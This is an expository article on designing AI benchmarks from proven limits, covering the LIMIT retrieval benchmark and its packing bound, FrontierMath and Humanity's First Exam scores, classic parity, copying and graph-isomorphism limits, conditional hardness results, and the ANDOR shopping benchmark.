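# Benchmarks that test proven limits of AI models: how to build them, judge their realism and read their results

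## What these benchmarks are and how they differ from benchmarks built to be hard

A theory-derived benchmark tests AI models on a kind of task that a theorem has already shown every model of a certain class must fail. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for document search, called LIMIT. One of its queries is "Who likes Quokkas?", and a matching document reads "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples." Leading embedding models, the standard neural tools for document search, struggled to find a fifth of the right documents even with a hundred results per query. This drew attention because many researchers had assumed that better data and larger models would overcome such failures, and the paper tied this one to a proven limit that training cannot remove.

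### Embeddings, relevance and recall

A retrieval system takes a query and ranks a collection of documents, best match first. Most neural systems do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that represent texts. The length of the list is the embedding dimension, and the largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 numbers. A single-vector model gives the query one embedding and each document one embedding. It scores a document by the inner product of the two, which it computes by multiplying the lists position by position and adding up the results. Nearly all current models scale their vectors to length one, so a high score means that the query and document vectors point in almost the same direction.

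A multi-vector model keeps one embedding per token (a word or a piece of one). ColBERT, the best-known example, finds the closest document token for each query token and adds up the similarity scores. The token "Quokkas" in the query can match the same token in Durben's document regardless of what else Durben likes. A single-vector model has to combine all of Durben's likes into one list of numbers.

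Keyword search is older and cruder. Its standard method, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Weller and colleagues point out that one can think of such a method as a single-vector model with a very high dimension, roughly one for each word in the vocabulary. BM25 gets a close to perfect score on LIMIT, but it can't match a search for "glasses" to a document that uses only the word "spectacles".

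Designers grade all of these systems against a relevance matrix, a table of zeros and ones showing which documents are relevant to which queries. The matrix below adapts an illustration by Weller and colleagues, adding tea to the last two documents so that every pair of documents is the answer to some query.

| | Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples. | Ovid Rahm likes Quokkas, Rabbits and Tea. | Leslie Laham likes Apples, Candy and Tea. |
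|---|---|---|---|
| Who likes Quokkas? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who likes Apples? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Who likes Tea? | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual score is recall@k, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first k results. If a model ranks the documents for the quokka query in the order Durben, Laham, Rahm, its recall@2 is one half and its recall@3 is one. Recall@k is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the collection, because a random ordering scores higher on a smaller one. A random ordering would average 0.2% on recall@100 for LIMIT's 50,000 documents, but about 43% on recall@20 for the 46-document version.

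### Three reasons a model can fail

A model with an embedding dimension of one must fail on one row of the table. Each document is then a single number. A positive query ranks the documents from the largest number to the smallest, and a negative query ranks them from the smallest to the largest, so the middle document is always in the top two. No query can return the two outer documents and leave out the middle one, whatever the training data and however large the network that computes the numbers. This is a representational limit, which means it is proven that no setting of a model's parameters, within a stated bound on some resource, can produce the required outputs. The resource here is the embedding dimension.

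The obstacle disappears in two dimensions. Suppose the three documents sit at equal angles around a circle, and each query points directly away from the document it should exclude. The excluded document then scores −1 and the other two score ½ each, so all three rows are correct.

Training may not find such an arrangement even if one exists. A real model has to compute its vectors from text, using an encoder whose parameters training adjusts a little at a time, and the encoder must also handle texts that were not in the training data. Learnability is whether training can find suitable parameters, given that they exist. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) shows that learning a single-vector retrieval model with nontrivial recall can be intractable for statistical-query algorithms, a broad family of methods that learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples.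 The paper also finds that models on realistic retrieval benchmarks often perform far below what the geometry of their document vectors would support.

Theorems about embedding dimension don't address whether a model can learn the embeddings, because they assume that every vector can be placed optimally. Some experiments don't address this either. The experiments in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) use free embeddings, which are vectors that the optimizer adjusts directly instead of an encoder computing them from text, so they test what vectors can represent but not what an encoder will learn.

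A model can also fail because the test inputs are unlike its training data. For example, an embedding model trained on web questions and encyclopedia passages may have had few training documents that only list what a person likes. In that case, suitable parameters exist, and training could find them if the data included enough such documents.

Each cause has its own remedy. A representational limit calls for more of the scarce resource or a different architecture. A learnability problem may yield to a different training method, and unfamiliar inputs may need only some similar training examples. Readers can't tell from a score alone which cause is responsible, which is why the LIMIT result became contentious. Weller and colleagues presented it as evidence of a limit set by dimension. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* cites two independent studies that concluded the difficulty comes mainly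 from general failures of learning or from relevant documents getting lost among irrelevant ones, rather than from the geometry.

### Choosing items by difficulty, by past errors and by theorem

Most benchmarks are difficulty-driven. Their designers pick items because experts find them hard or because current models get them wrong, without relying on a theorem.

FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organization Epoch AI, selects problems that are hard for experts. The problem writers, mostly mathematics professors and postdocs, each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a problem with an automatically checkable answer. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), gives the history of the benchmark's scores. At the launch in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and all models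 together had solved three problems across all their attempts. Epoch AI once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 50 problems, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43, after a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 and removed 7. These changes cannot account for a rise of more than ninety points, but they show a risk in reading any low score, because errors in the answer key limit how high any model can score.

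The 5% revealed very little about larger models, and an attempt to measure a ceiling directly shows why. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the easier Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29% of the problems and all 32 together solved 46%, with a smaller gain at each doubling of the number of runs. Pooling the results of every model on record gave 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that even endless repetition would stop below 70%. This careful estimate applied to the models of October 2025. In the same article, Epoch AI expected later models to reach 70% on a single run within months, and less than a year afterwards GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the harder tier. A low score on a test like this measures only current models, so predictions about their successors have to be based on the trend in scores.

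The high score is easier to interpret. It means that a model can solve research-level problems with checkable answers. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, found the AI's solution close to the intended one, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. Hard problems remain in mathematics, though, and 量子位 reports that Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which requires formally verified proofs.

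Selecting by past model errors produces a very different test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to contain questions that people find easy and models sometimes miss, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The designers kept a starting question only if at least one model from a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four attempts and at least three of four human raters solved it. They then wrote close variants of each question, again keeping only those that at least one model got wrong. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four.

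The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the designers require four correct answers in a row on all four prompts in a family, the same models average 85.8%. The lost points rarely reflect a missing ability. A model that lacked the skill a family tests should tend to fail all four prompts together, but this link was weak among the top twelve models. Their perfect family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points more common than they would be if each prompt failed independently. Even a failure that most models share need not indicate a representational limit. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, yet all 18 together made only 11 errors in 324 attempts on the other three prompts.

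So a low score here is weak evidence about the next model. Larger models generally did better, with exceptions such as Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 85.8% on the strict measure, while the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored only 80.5%. Sometimes the same model passes when given more time to reason. Carbon rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort on the mathematical and algorithmic families, but gained only about three points on the vision families. A high score means that a model is consistent on questions that earlier models had trouble with. Kelly and colleagues caution that items chosen to expose blind spots are not a sample of everyday queries, and a new model may have blind spots that the old panel did not.

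A theorem's predictions apply even to models nobody has trained yet. No single-vector model with an embedding dimension of one can solve the three-document table, and a network a thousand times larger would do no better if its output were still a single number. The prediction holds only while the resource, here the embedding dimension, stays bounded. A model with more parameters often has a longer embedding too, so the same limit may not apply to it. The prediction also holds only if the instance, meaning the particular finite test set, lies beyond the limit. Many theorems cover an infinite family of tasks but imply nothing about its small members.

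Even then, the theorem usually rules out only a perfect score. The one-dimensional model can still get two of the three queries right and find one of the two documents for the third, for an average recall@2 of 83%. To predict a score of 20%, a theorem would have to bound the number of unavoidable mistakes. Weller and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no theoretical result for the case where a user tolerates some errors.

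A perfect score is surprising on a test that lies beyond the proven limit. It cannot refute the proof, so either the model falls outside the class the proof covers, perhaps because it uses several vectors per text, or the test contains a shortcut its designers missed.

### Earlier tests built from theorems

Researchers have taken test tasks from impossibility proofs since the early days of neural networks. The oldest is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a perceptron, a simple network that adds up the weighted outputs of its units, can compute parity only if at least one unit receives the entire input. This is because flipping any single bit changes the answer.

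Half a century later, theorists asked whether transformers, the architecture of today's language models, could do the same task. They also studied bracket languages, in which every opening bracket in a string must have a matching closing bracket in the right place. This work treats a transformer as a language recognizer, which reads a string and accepts or rejects it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each working on all positions in parallel, much as a circuit of bounded depth does.

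They also stress that small choices in the formal model can change the results a great deal, as with parity. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention, in which a position draws only on whichever positions score highest, cannot recognize parity or a language with two kinds of bracket. Practical models use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that recognizes parity perfectly. Trained transformers nevertheless tended to fail on strings longer than those in their training data, so for softmax transformers the remaining question was whether they could learn parity. Kolaitis and Sengupta also note that transformers with chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, are strictly more powerful than transformers without it.

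Copying tasks test a limit of recurrent models, which read one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. A memory of *b* bits has at most 2^*b* states, while an alphabet of *V* symbols yields *V*^*n* strings of length *n*. Once *V*^*n* exceeds 2^*b*, two different strings must leave the memory in the same state. The model then produces the same output for both and copies at least one of them wrongly. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved a bound of this type in *Repeat After Me* (2024). They also found that transformers, which keep the whole input available, copied far better than state space models, which are recurrent. Recall tasks test the same limit with a phone book. The model reads a long list of names and numbers before it sees the name to look up, so its memory has to hold every entry.

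Graph-isomorphism tests are the clearest example. A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, and two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in their node labels. The Weisfeiler–Leman test, from 1968, gives every node the same color, then repeatedly recolors each node according to its own color and those of its neighbors. It then compares the final color counts of the two graphs. Keyulu Xu and colleagues, and separately Christopher Morris and colleagues, proved in 2019 that standard graph neural networks cannot distinguish any two graphs that this test cannot distinguish. For example, every node has exactly two neighbors in both a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. The test therefore gives all the nodes the same color at every step, and a standard network gives both graphs the same output if all the nodes start with identical features. Designers built benchmarks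 from pairs like this one.

In those benchmarks, the proof applies to every item. LIMIT is less tightly connected to its proof, but its sentences look like something a person might type into a search box, unlike bit strings or unlabeled graphs. Its theorem concerns what happens as the number of document combinations grows. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) points out that the theorem does not imply that LIMIT's finite relevance matrix needs a large embedding dimension.

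## Choosing a proven limit that a test can target

Before writing any test items, a designer can find a gap like the one between LIMIT and its theorem by comparing the planned test with each part of the theorem. Most limit theorems have the form "no model in a given class, with at most a given amount of some resource, can do every task in a given family to a given standard." Many also depend on an unproven assumption. If the planned test differs from the theorem on any of these points, the theorem no longer predicts the test's scores.

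### The parts of a limit theorem

The copying bound is a simple example. It covers all recurrent models, and the resource is their memory, measured in bits. The task is to copy any string of a given length, and success means copying every one exactly. The proof only counts strings and memory states, so it needs no unproved assumption.

A designer can use this bound to calculate how long the test strings must be. Each letter of a 26-letter alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, so a model with a memory of one million bits must confuse some strings longer than about 213,000 letters. The theorem does not rule out success on shorter strings, so any failure on them has another cause.

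The class of models a proof covers needs careful reading, because theorists prove results about simplified versions of real architectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta's formal model leaves out layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors inside a transformer. They warn that layer normalization can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how one models it. A proof about transformers that answer immediately also doesn't cover the same transformers when they can write a chain of thought first.

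For transformers, Kolaitis and Sengupta list the resources as layers, attention heads (units that compare positions in parallel), embedding dimension, numerical precision and the number of intermediate tokens. Theorists usually hold the layers and heads constant and often let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. The theoretical transformer accepts inputs of any length, but a real one has a fixed context window, such as 256,000 tokens. A theorem can therefore prove that a transformer fails on all sufficiently long inputs without showing that any of them fit in the window.

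A theorem and a test can also have different standards of success. A proof that rules out exact answers may still allow very good approximations. A theorem may also have a stricter standard than the test's scoring rule, as the theorem behind LIMIT does.

### The packing bound behind LIMIT

The current version of the LIMIT paper (ICLR 2026) uses a bound that Weller and colleagues derive by packing balls into a larger ball. They consider *n* documents and require every set of *k* documents to be the answer to some query. All vectors have length one, so scores run from −1 to 1. A query realizes a set with margin γ if every document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The margin therefore cannot exceed 1.

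Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* documents out of *n*. If *d* dimensions are enough to realize every set with margin γ, then

C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*.

The proof has five steps. Here *u*_S is the query vector for a set *S*, and *v*_i is the vector of document *i*.

1. Take two different sets, *S* and *T*, of *k* documents each. Because they have the same size, *S* contains some document *i* that *T* lacks, and *T* contains some document *j* that *S* lacks.
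2. The query for *S* scores *i* at least 2γ above *j*, so *u*_S · (*v*_i − *v*_j) ≥ 2γ. The query for *T* does the reverse, so *u*_T · (*v*_j − *v*_i) ≥ 2γ. Adding these gives (*u*_S − *u*_T) · (*v*_i − *v*_j) ≥ 4γ.
3. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The difference between two unit vectors has length at most 2, so *u*_S − *u*_T must have length at least 2γ. Any two query vectors are therefore at least 2γ apart.
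4. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls do not overlap. Since every query vector is at distance 1 from the origin, all the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. The volume of a ball in *d* dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power *d*. The small balls cannot have more volume in total than the large one, so C(*n*, *k*) × γ^*d* ≤ (1 + γ)^*d*. Dividing by γ^*d* gives the bound.

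Taking logarithms gives a minimum dimension, *d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ). For γ = 0.1, which is a score gap of 0.2, the denominator is log 11, or about 2.40 in natural logarithms. For ten documents chosen from a million, the numerator is about 123. Dividing gives 51.3, so the embeddings need at least 52 dimensions. The table gives the minimums that Weller and colleagues calculate for other sizes.

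| Documents | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6 | 23 | 135 | trivial |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Most web-scale search systems shorten or compress their embeddings to fewer than 1,000 dimensions, well below the 3,296 required for sets of 1,000 relevant documents. At ten million documents, the requirement rises to 4,257 dimensions, slightly more than the largest research embeddings have. But LIMIT has only two relevant documents per query, and for pairs the bound is just 21 dimensions, even with a hundred billion documents.

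The bound also depends on γ. Weller and colleagues describe 0.1 as roughly standard in practice, and argue that a search system needs some gap to withstand messy data and compressed vectors. Lowering γ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the minimum for a million documents from 52 to 27 dimensions for sets of ten, and from 3,296 to 1,713 for sets of 1,000. A designer who uses the bound should therefore measure the gaps that the tested models produce.

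The proof needs only different sets of the same size, so it also applies to a test that includes only some of the possible sets. A test with *M* such sets exceeds the bound only if *M* is greater than (1 + 1/γ)^*d*. For γ = 0.1 and ten dimensions, the test would need about 26 billion queries. Nobody could write enough queries to exceed the bound for an ordinary embedding model. The theorem is therefore much more relevant to the range of queries users might make of a large collection than to a test of a thousand questions.

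### What changed from the first version of the paper

The first version, from August 2025, used sign rank instead. The rank of a matrix of scores is the smallest number of dimensions that vectors need for their inner products to produce those scores. The sign rank of a pattern of plus and minus signs is the lowest rank of any real matrix whose entries have those signs. In a relevance matrix, relevant documents get a plus and irrelevant ones a minus.

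The table about quokkas, apples and tea becomes three rows of signs: (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +). In a rank-one matrix, all rows are multiples of a single row, so any two have either identical or exactly opposite signs, which rules out this pattern. The circular arrangement of the three documents gives a matrix with these signs, where each row contains the scores ½, ½ and −1. That matrix has rank two, so the sign rank is two.

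Weller and colleagues prove that the dimension needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign rank or one less. It can be one less because each query may have its own cutoff between relevant and irrelevant scores, while sign rank puts every cutoff at zero. This result helps a designer because it applies to any particular relevance matrix and gives the required dimension almost exactly.

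The proof in the first version was correct, but it did not support the paper's main message. Noga Alon and colleagues had shown in 1985 that for the matrix of all possible sets of *k* documents, the sign rank depends only on *k*, and 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough however large the collection is. The limit that the proof established was far below the dimensions that real models use, and adding documents did not raise it.

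The current theorem also limits precision, which makes the required dimension grow with the collection. In general, the 1985 construction needs infinitely precise numbers, because the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be extremely close. Requiring a minimum gap between those scores excludes such arrangements. The theorem therefore now concerns whether vectors can rank the documents correctly with a given gap, rather than whether they can rank them correctly at all.

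The theorem requires a minimum gap γ between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, but LIMIT is graded by recall@k, which depends only on the order of the documents. A model that scores both relevant documents 0.001 above the rest gets full recall, yet it fails the theorem's condition at γ = 0.1. The packing bound therefore cannot predict recall below 100% unless the designer also shows that the tested models cannot work with gaps smaller than γ.

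### Worst-case theorems do not identify the failing tasks

The packing bound can show that a model cannot realize some sets of documents, without identifying those sets. For example, at γ = 0.1, a model with 1,024 dimensions can realize at most about 10^1066 of the roughly 10^3432 possible sets of 1,000 documents from a collection of a million, so it almost certainly cannot realize a set drawn at random.

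Unlike random sets, the documents that answer a real query usually share a subject, and training tends to place such documents close together. An embedding model could therefore be able to return every set that people ask for. Weller and colleagues concede that they cannot prove in advance which types of combinations will fail, and that embedding models may solve some instruction-following or reasoning tasks perfectly.

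A designer has to close this gap in some other way, most simply by choosing a theorem that applies to each test item separately, as the Weisfeiler–Leman results do for pairs of graphs. Alternatively, the test can include every combination in a small collection, so that any unreachable one is among the queries. This works only if the collection is large enough that at least one combination must fail.

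LIMIT resembles the second approach. Its 1,000 queries are taken from the 1,035 possible pairs of 46 documents. In the first version of the paper, Weller and colleagues said they could not prove which relevance matrix was hardest, because sign rank is notoriously hard to establish. They speculated from intuition that a more densely interconnected matrix would be harder.

### Conditional theorems and the refutations of October 2026

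Some limit theorems hold only if a conjecture about computation is true. For many years the usual choice was a conjecture about satisfiability. The *k*-SAT problem is to decide whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most *k* variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in *n*. Its strong form, SETH, was the conjecture that for large *k* no method is much faster than trying every setting.

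Both hypotheses are false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026. For every fixed *k*, these algorithms solve the problem in 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which contradicts both.

Theorems that assume SETH are still valid as implications, but they no longer establish their conclusions, which may still be true. Finding what now supports a conclusion requires tracing its proof back to the weakest assumption it uses.

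In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) studied faster substitutes for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares every position in its input with every other. Attention takes time proportional to the square of the input length, while substitutes such as the state space model Mamba run in almost linear time. Alman and Yu argued that no such substitute can find the most similar or least similar pair in a list of *n* documents. They represented each document by a vector of zeros and ones marking which keywords it contains, and measured similarity by the angle between vectors.

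Their proof for the least similar pair uses orthogonal vectors, the problem of deciding whether any two vectors in a list have no ones in the same position. Two documents with no keyword in common have a similarity of exactly zero, so a method that finds the least similar pair also solves orthogonal vectors. A method that only gets within a fixed factor of the lowest similarity would solve it too, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

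In 2005, Ryan Williams reduced satisfiability to orthogonal vectors. His construction splits the *n* variables into two halves and lists all 2^(*n*/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one position per condition, containing a zero if the setting meets that condition and a one if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when their combined setting meets every condition. An algorithm for orthogonal vectors that is substantially faster than quadratic would therefore refute SETH.

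Nobody knows how to reverse the construction and turn a fast satisfiability algorithm into a fast algorithm for an arbitrary list of vectors. The orthogonal vectors conjecture, which holds that the problem needs roughly quadratic time, is still open (Chukhin, 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). The best known algorithm is only slightly faster than comparing all pairs.

Alman and Yu write that their hardness results follow from either SETH or the orthogonal vectors conjecture. They state the theorem for the least similar pair under either assumption. Their theorem for an approximately most similar pair mentions only SETH, but its corollary mentions both.

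The limits on attention itself also depend on conjectures. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) explains that several proofs published under SETH use the orthogonal vectors problem as an intermediate step, so they hold directly under the orthogonal vectors conjecture. One is a 2023 result by Josh Alman and Zhao Song for vectors whose dimension grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the numbers in the vectors are small enough, an algorithm can closely approximate attention in nearly linear time. Once the numbers reach a certain size, the same accuracy requires roughly quadratic time if the conjecture holds.

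| Published result | Assumption when published | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the least similar pair of documents takes quadratic time (Alman and Yu) | SETH or orthogonal vectors | Depends on orthogonal vectors |
| Finding an approximately most similar pair takes quadratic time (Alman and Yu) | SETH in the theorem, either one in the corollary | Depends on orthogonal vectors |
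| A single attention unit can detect an orthogonal pair (Alman and Yu) | None | Proved |
| Approximating attention takes quadratic time when the numbers are large (Alman and Song) | SETH | Depends on orthogonal vectors |

So only half of the separation that Alman and Yu claimed between transformers and their substitutes is proved. An attention unit can solve the task, but substitutes that use less compute may be able to solve it too. The evidence that they cannot is now weaker, because SETH was one of the main reasons to believe the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Chukhin reports that a related conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero, was refuted in October as well, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) followed in November.

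Some support remains because a relative of SETH that allows conditions of any length is still open, as Brunner and colleagues note. If it is true, Williams's construction shows that orthogonal vectors takes roughly quadratic time when the vectors may be long. Brunner and colleagues also show that many limits proved under ETH still hold, in slightly weaker form, under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which allows algorithms a little faster than exponential. That hypothesis is too weak to support the quadratic limits, because satisfiability would still take exponential time even with a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors.

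Chukhin proves part of the conjecture outright, but only for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, which such circuits cannot do efficiently, so the proof does not extend to them.

Satisfiability may remain just as hard in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the algorithms it studies gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems below about 2^6000 variables, more than anyone could write down. But the proofs about attention used SETH as a statement about arbitrarily large inputs, so rescuing them by appealing to practical hardness would require a new hypothesis about inputs of realistic size and new proofs built on it. Alman and Yu's limit also applies only to sufficiently large inputs, and it guarantees only that a substitute fails on some lists of documents, so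 the substitute could still be right on nearly all the lists in a test.

The dimension also matters. Huang and Chen give an algorithm for attention that beats quadratic time whenever the dimension stays fixed as the input grows. Its running time is nearly linear in two or three dimensions and grows roughly as *n* to the power 1.94 in 64 dimensions. The quadratic limits therefore apply only if the dimension grows with the input, even if very slowly.

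The packing bound, the copying bound and the Weisfeiler–Leman results do not depend on any conjecture, so the refutations do not affect them. Circuit-complexity limits on transformers often depend on a different unproved assumption, about which circuits can simulate which others.

### A checklist for a candidate theorem

- Write out the models, the resource, the tasks, the standard of success and the assumptions in one sentence. Reject the theorem if the models to be tested fall outside its class, as multi-vector models do for the packing bound.
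- Look for a known construction that solves the same tasks within the resource limit. For LIMIT's first theorem, a result from 1985 had already shown that a handful of dimensions was enough.
- Put the real models' dimension, memory or precision into the formula and calculate the smallest test that exceeds the limit. Reject the theorem if that test is too large to build, or if the theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" inputs and gives no way to calculate a size.
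- Compare the theorem's standard of success with the planned scoring rule. If the theorem requires a margin and the score depends only on order, either change the score or show that the models need the margin.
- Find out whether the theorem implies failure on every item, on a known share of items or only somewhere in the family. In the last case, accept it only if the test can include enough of the family to guarantee a failure.
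- Trace every unproved assumption to the weakest one that the proof needs, and check whether it is still open. State it next to the benchmark's main claim, with the date of the check.
- Try to phrase a few of the tasks as requests that someone might really make. If the only tasks that provably fail are arbitrary sets or strings, the theorem can support a laboratory test but not a claim about ordinary use.

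## Turning the theorem into a task in plain language

A limit on embedding dimension concerns tables of zeros and ones, so a designer needs sentences whose meaning reproduces the chosen table. To build LIMIT, Weller and colleagues first decided which documents should answer each query, then wrote documents that made those answers correct.

### A toy version with four people

Four people form six pairs. To make every pair the answer to some query, choose six items, assign one to each pair, and add it to both people's documents:

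- Ana Brook likes Quokkas, Apples and Tea.
- Ben Castle likes Quokkas, Chess and Kites.
- Cleo Dunn likes Apples, Chess and Jazz.
- Dan Ellery likes Tea, Kites and Jazz.

Each query asks about one item, which gives this relevance matrix:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who likes Quokkas? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who likes Apples? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Who likes Tea? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
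| Who likes Chess? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who likes Kites? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Who likes Jazz? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody has to judge relevance, because the labels follow from the lists.

Suppose the designer wants only five queries and drops jazz. Cleo and Dan would then have shorter documents than Ana and Ben, and some retrieval methods score short documents differently. The designer can even out the lengths by giving Cleo and Dan one filler each, meaning an item that appears in no query. To make the search harder, the designer can also add people who like only fillers and so are never correct answers.

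### The choices behind LIMIT

LIMIT has 1,000 queries, enough for statistically reliable scores and few enough to run quickly. Each query has two relevant documents, partly for simplicity and partly to match established question-answering datasets such as HotpotQA. One relevant document per query would leave no combinations to test. If each query had three, 20 people would cover the 1,000 queries because they form 1,140 trios, but each person would belong to 171 trios and need 171 items. Weller and colleagues wanted fewer than 50 items per person to keep the documents short.

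The number of people follows from the number of queries. Forty-five people form 990 pairs, ten too few for 1,000 queries, while 46 people form 1,035. Each of the 46 belongs to 45 pairs and so needs up to 45 items, which just fits the length limit. Because that limit allows at most 49 items each, no more than 50 people can all be paired with one another, which gives 1,225 queries. A version with 10,000 queries would need 142 people with about 141 items each.

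Weller and colleagues deliberately used nearly every pair because they suspected, but had not proved, that the most interconnected matrix is the hardest. They measured interconnection by adding up each query's overlap with all the other queries. The overlap of two queries is the number of relevant documents they share, divided by the number of distinct relevant documents they have in total. Two LIMIT queries that share a person overlap by one third, and each query shares a person with up to 88 others. The average sum for a LIMIT query is 28.5, compared with 0.59 for the most interconnected of the four other datasets they checked.

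They also built versions with sparser patterns. One gives every query two new people, as if the toy version had only the quokka and jazz queries. Another forms a chain in which each query shares one person with the query before it, like quokkas, chess, jazz and tea in the toy version. A third picks pairs at random. All the models they tested scored much lower on the dense version.

This result doesn't show that the density of the matrix causes the low scores, because the documents differ too. When each of 1,000 queries has two people of its own, every relevant document contains one queried item and dozens of fillers. In the dense version, a relevant document contains about 43 queried items and only a few fillers. A trained model also embeds each text separately, so its result on one query doesn't depend on the other queries in the test. If someone kept LIMIT's documents but asked only 23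 of its queries, chosen so that no two share a person, the matrix would be as sparse as possible, but the model's results on those 23 queries would stay the same.

Weller and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to list items a person might like. Likes are plentiful and rarely conflict, since someone can like Hawaiian pizza and dislike pepperoni. Birthplaces would not work, because a person can have 45 likes but only one birthplace. The researchers then repeatedly asked the model to remove duplicates and hypernyms, which are general terms that cover other items on the list, as "fruit" covers "apples". They also checked the worst failures of BM25 keyword search for overlapping items. The final list has 1,850 items.

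Each LIMIT query asks about a single item. The older dataset QUEST instead combines items with "and", "or" and "not", in queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". Weller and colleagues avoided such combinations because they make queries difficult for reasons unrelated to the relevance matrix. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) presents LIMIT+, which keeps LIMIT's 50,000 documents but has 700 queries, most of which combine items, such as "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" Each query has about 37 relevant documents on average. Combining items produces many more sets of answers without lengthening the documents, but a model may fail because it mishandles "not".

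Every document also has a random first and last name from public lists, so the name gives no clue to what the person likes. Random filler items bring all the documents to the same number of items. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts that number at 48.

The full version has 50,000 documents, which Weller and colleagues considered hard but still fairly small for a search collection. Only 46 of them answer any query. The small version contains just those 46, so it tests whether a model can tell the relevant people apart when nobody else is in the collection.

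### ANDOR, a shopping test built from a logical formula

In August 2026, a team at Microsoft Research India started from a theorem about a specific logical rule. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* introduces their benchmark, ANDOR, which uses the Minsky–Papert function, named after the two researchers who proved the parity result for perceptrons. The function takes a grid of zeros and ones and outputs one if every row contains at least one 1. For a grid *z* with *m* rows and *L* columns, it is

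MP(*z*) = AND over rows *i* of (OR over columns *j* of *z*_ij).

In ANDOR, each row is a product category such as color, and each column is a value the shopper would accept. A product is relevant if it has at least one accepted value in every category the shopper names. The table shows three of the nine categories in one of the paper's sample queries, with a relevant product and a near miss.

| Category | Values the shopper accepts | Relevant product | Near miss |
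|---|---|---|---|
| Color | black, cream, brown, purple | **black**, pink | charcoal, **cream**, gold |
| Material | denim, polyester, modal, satin, chiffon | linen, viscose, canvas, **chiffon** | linen, spandex, **chiffon** |
| Occasion | office, lounge, beach, formal, semi formal, date night, ceremony, hiking | workout, **date night**, **hiking** | casual, school, dinner, resort |

The near miss satisfies the other eight categories and fails only on occasion.

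The vocabulary has 20 categories with 20 values each. A product description covers 11 to 15 categories and gives two to four values in each. Each of the 1,000 test queries names seven to nine categories and has exactly two relevant products. The team made nine versions of every query. The narrowest accepts about 3.5 values per category and the widest about 11.5. They widened the queries only by adding accepted values, so a product that satisfies the narrowest version also satisfies all the wider ones.

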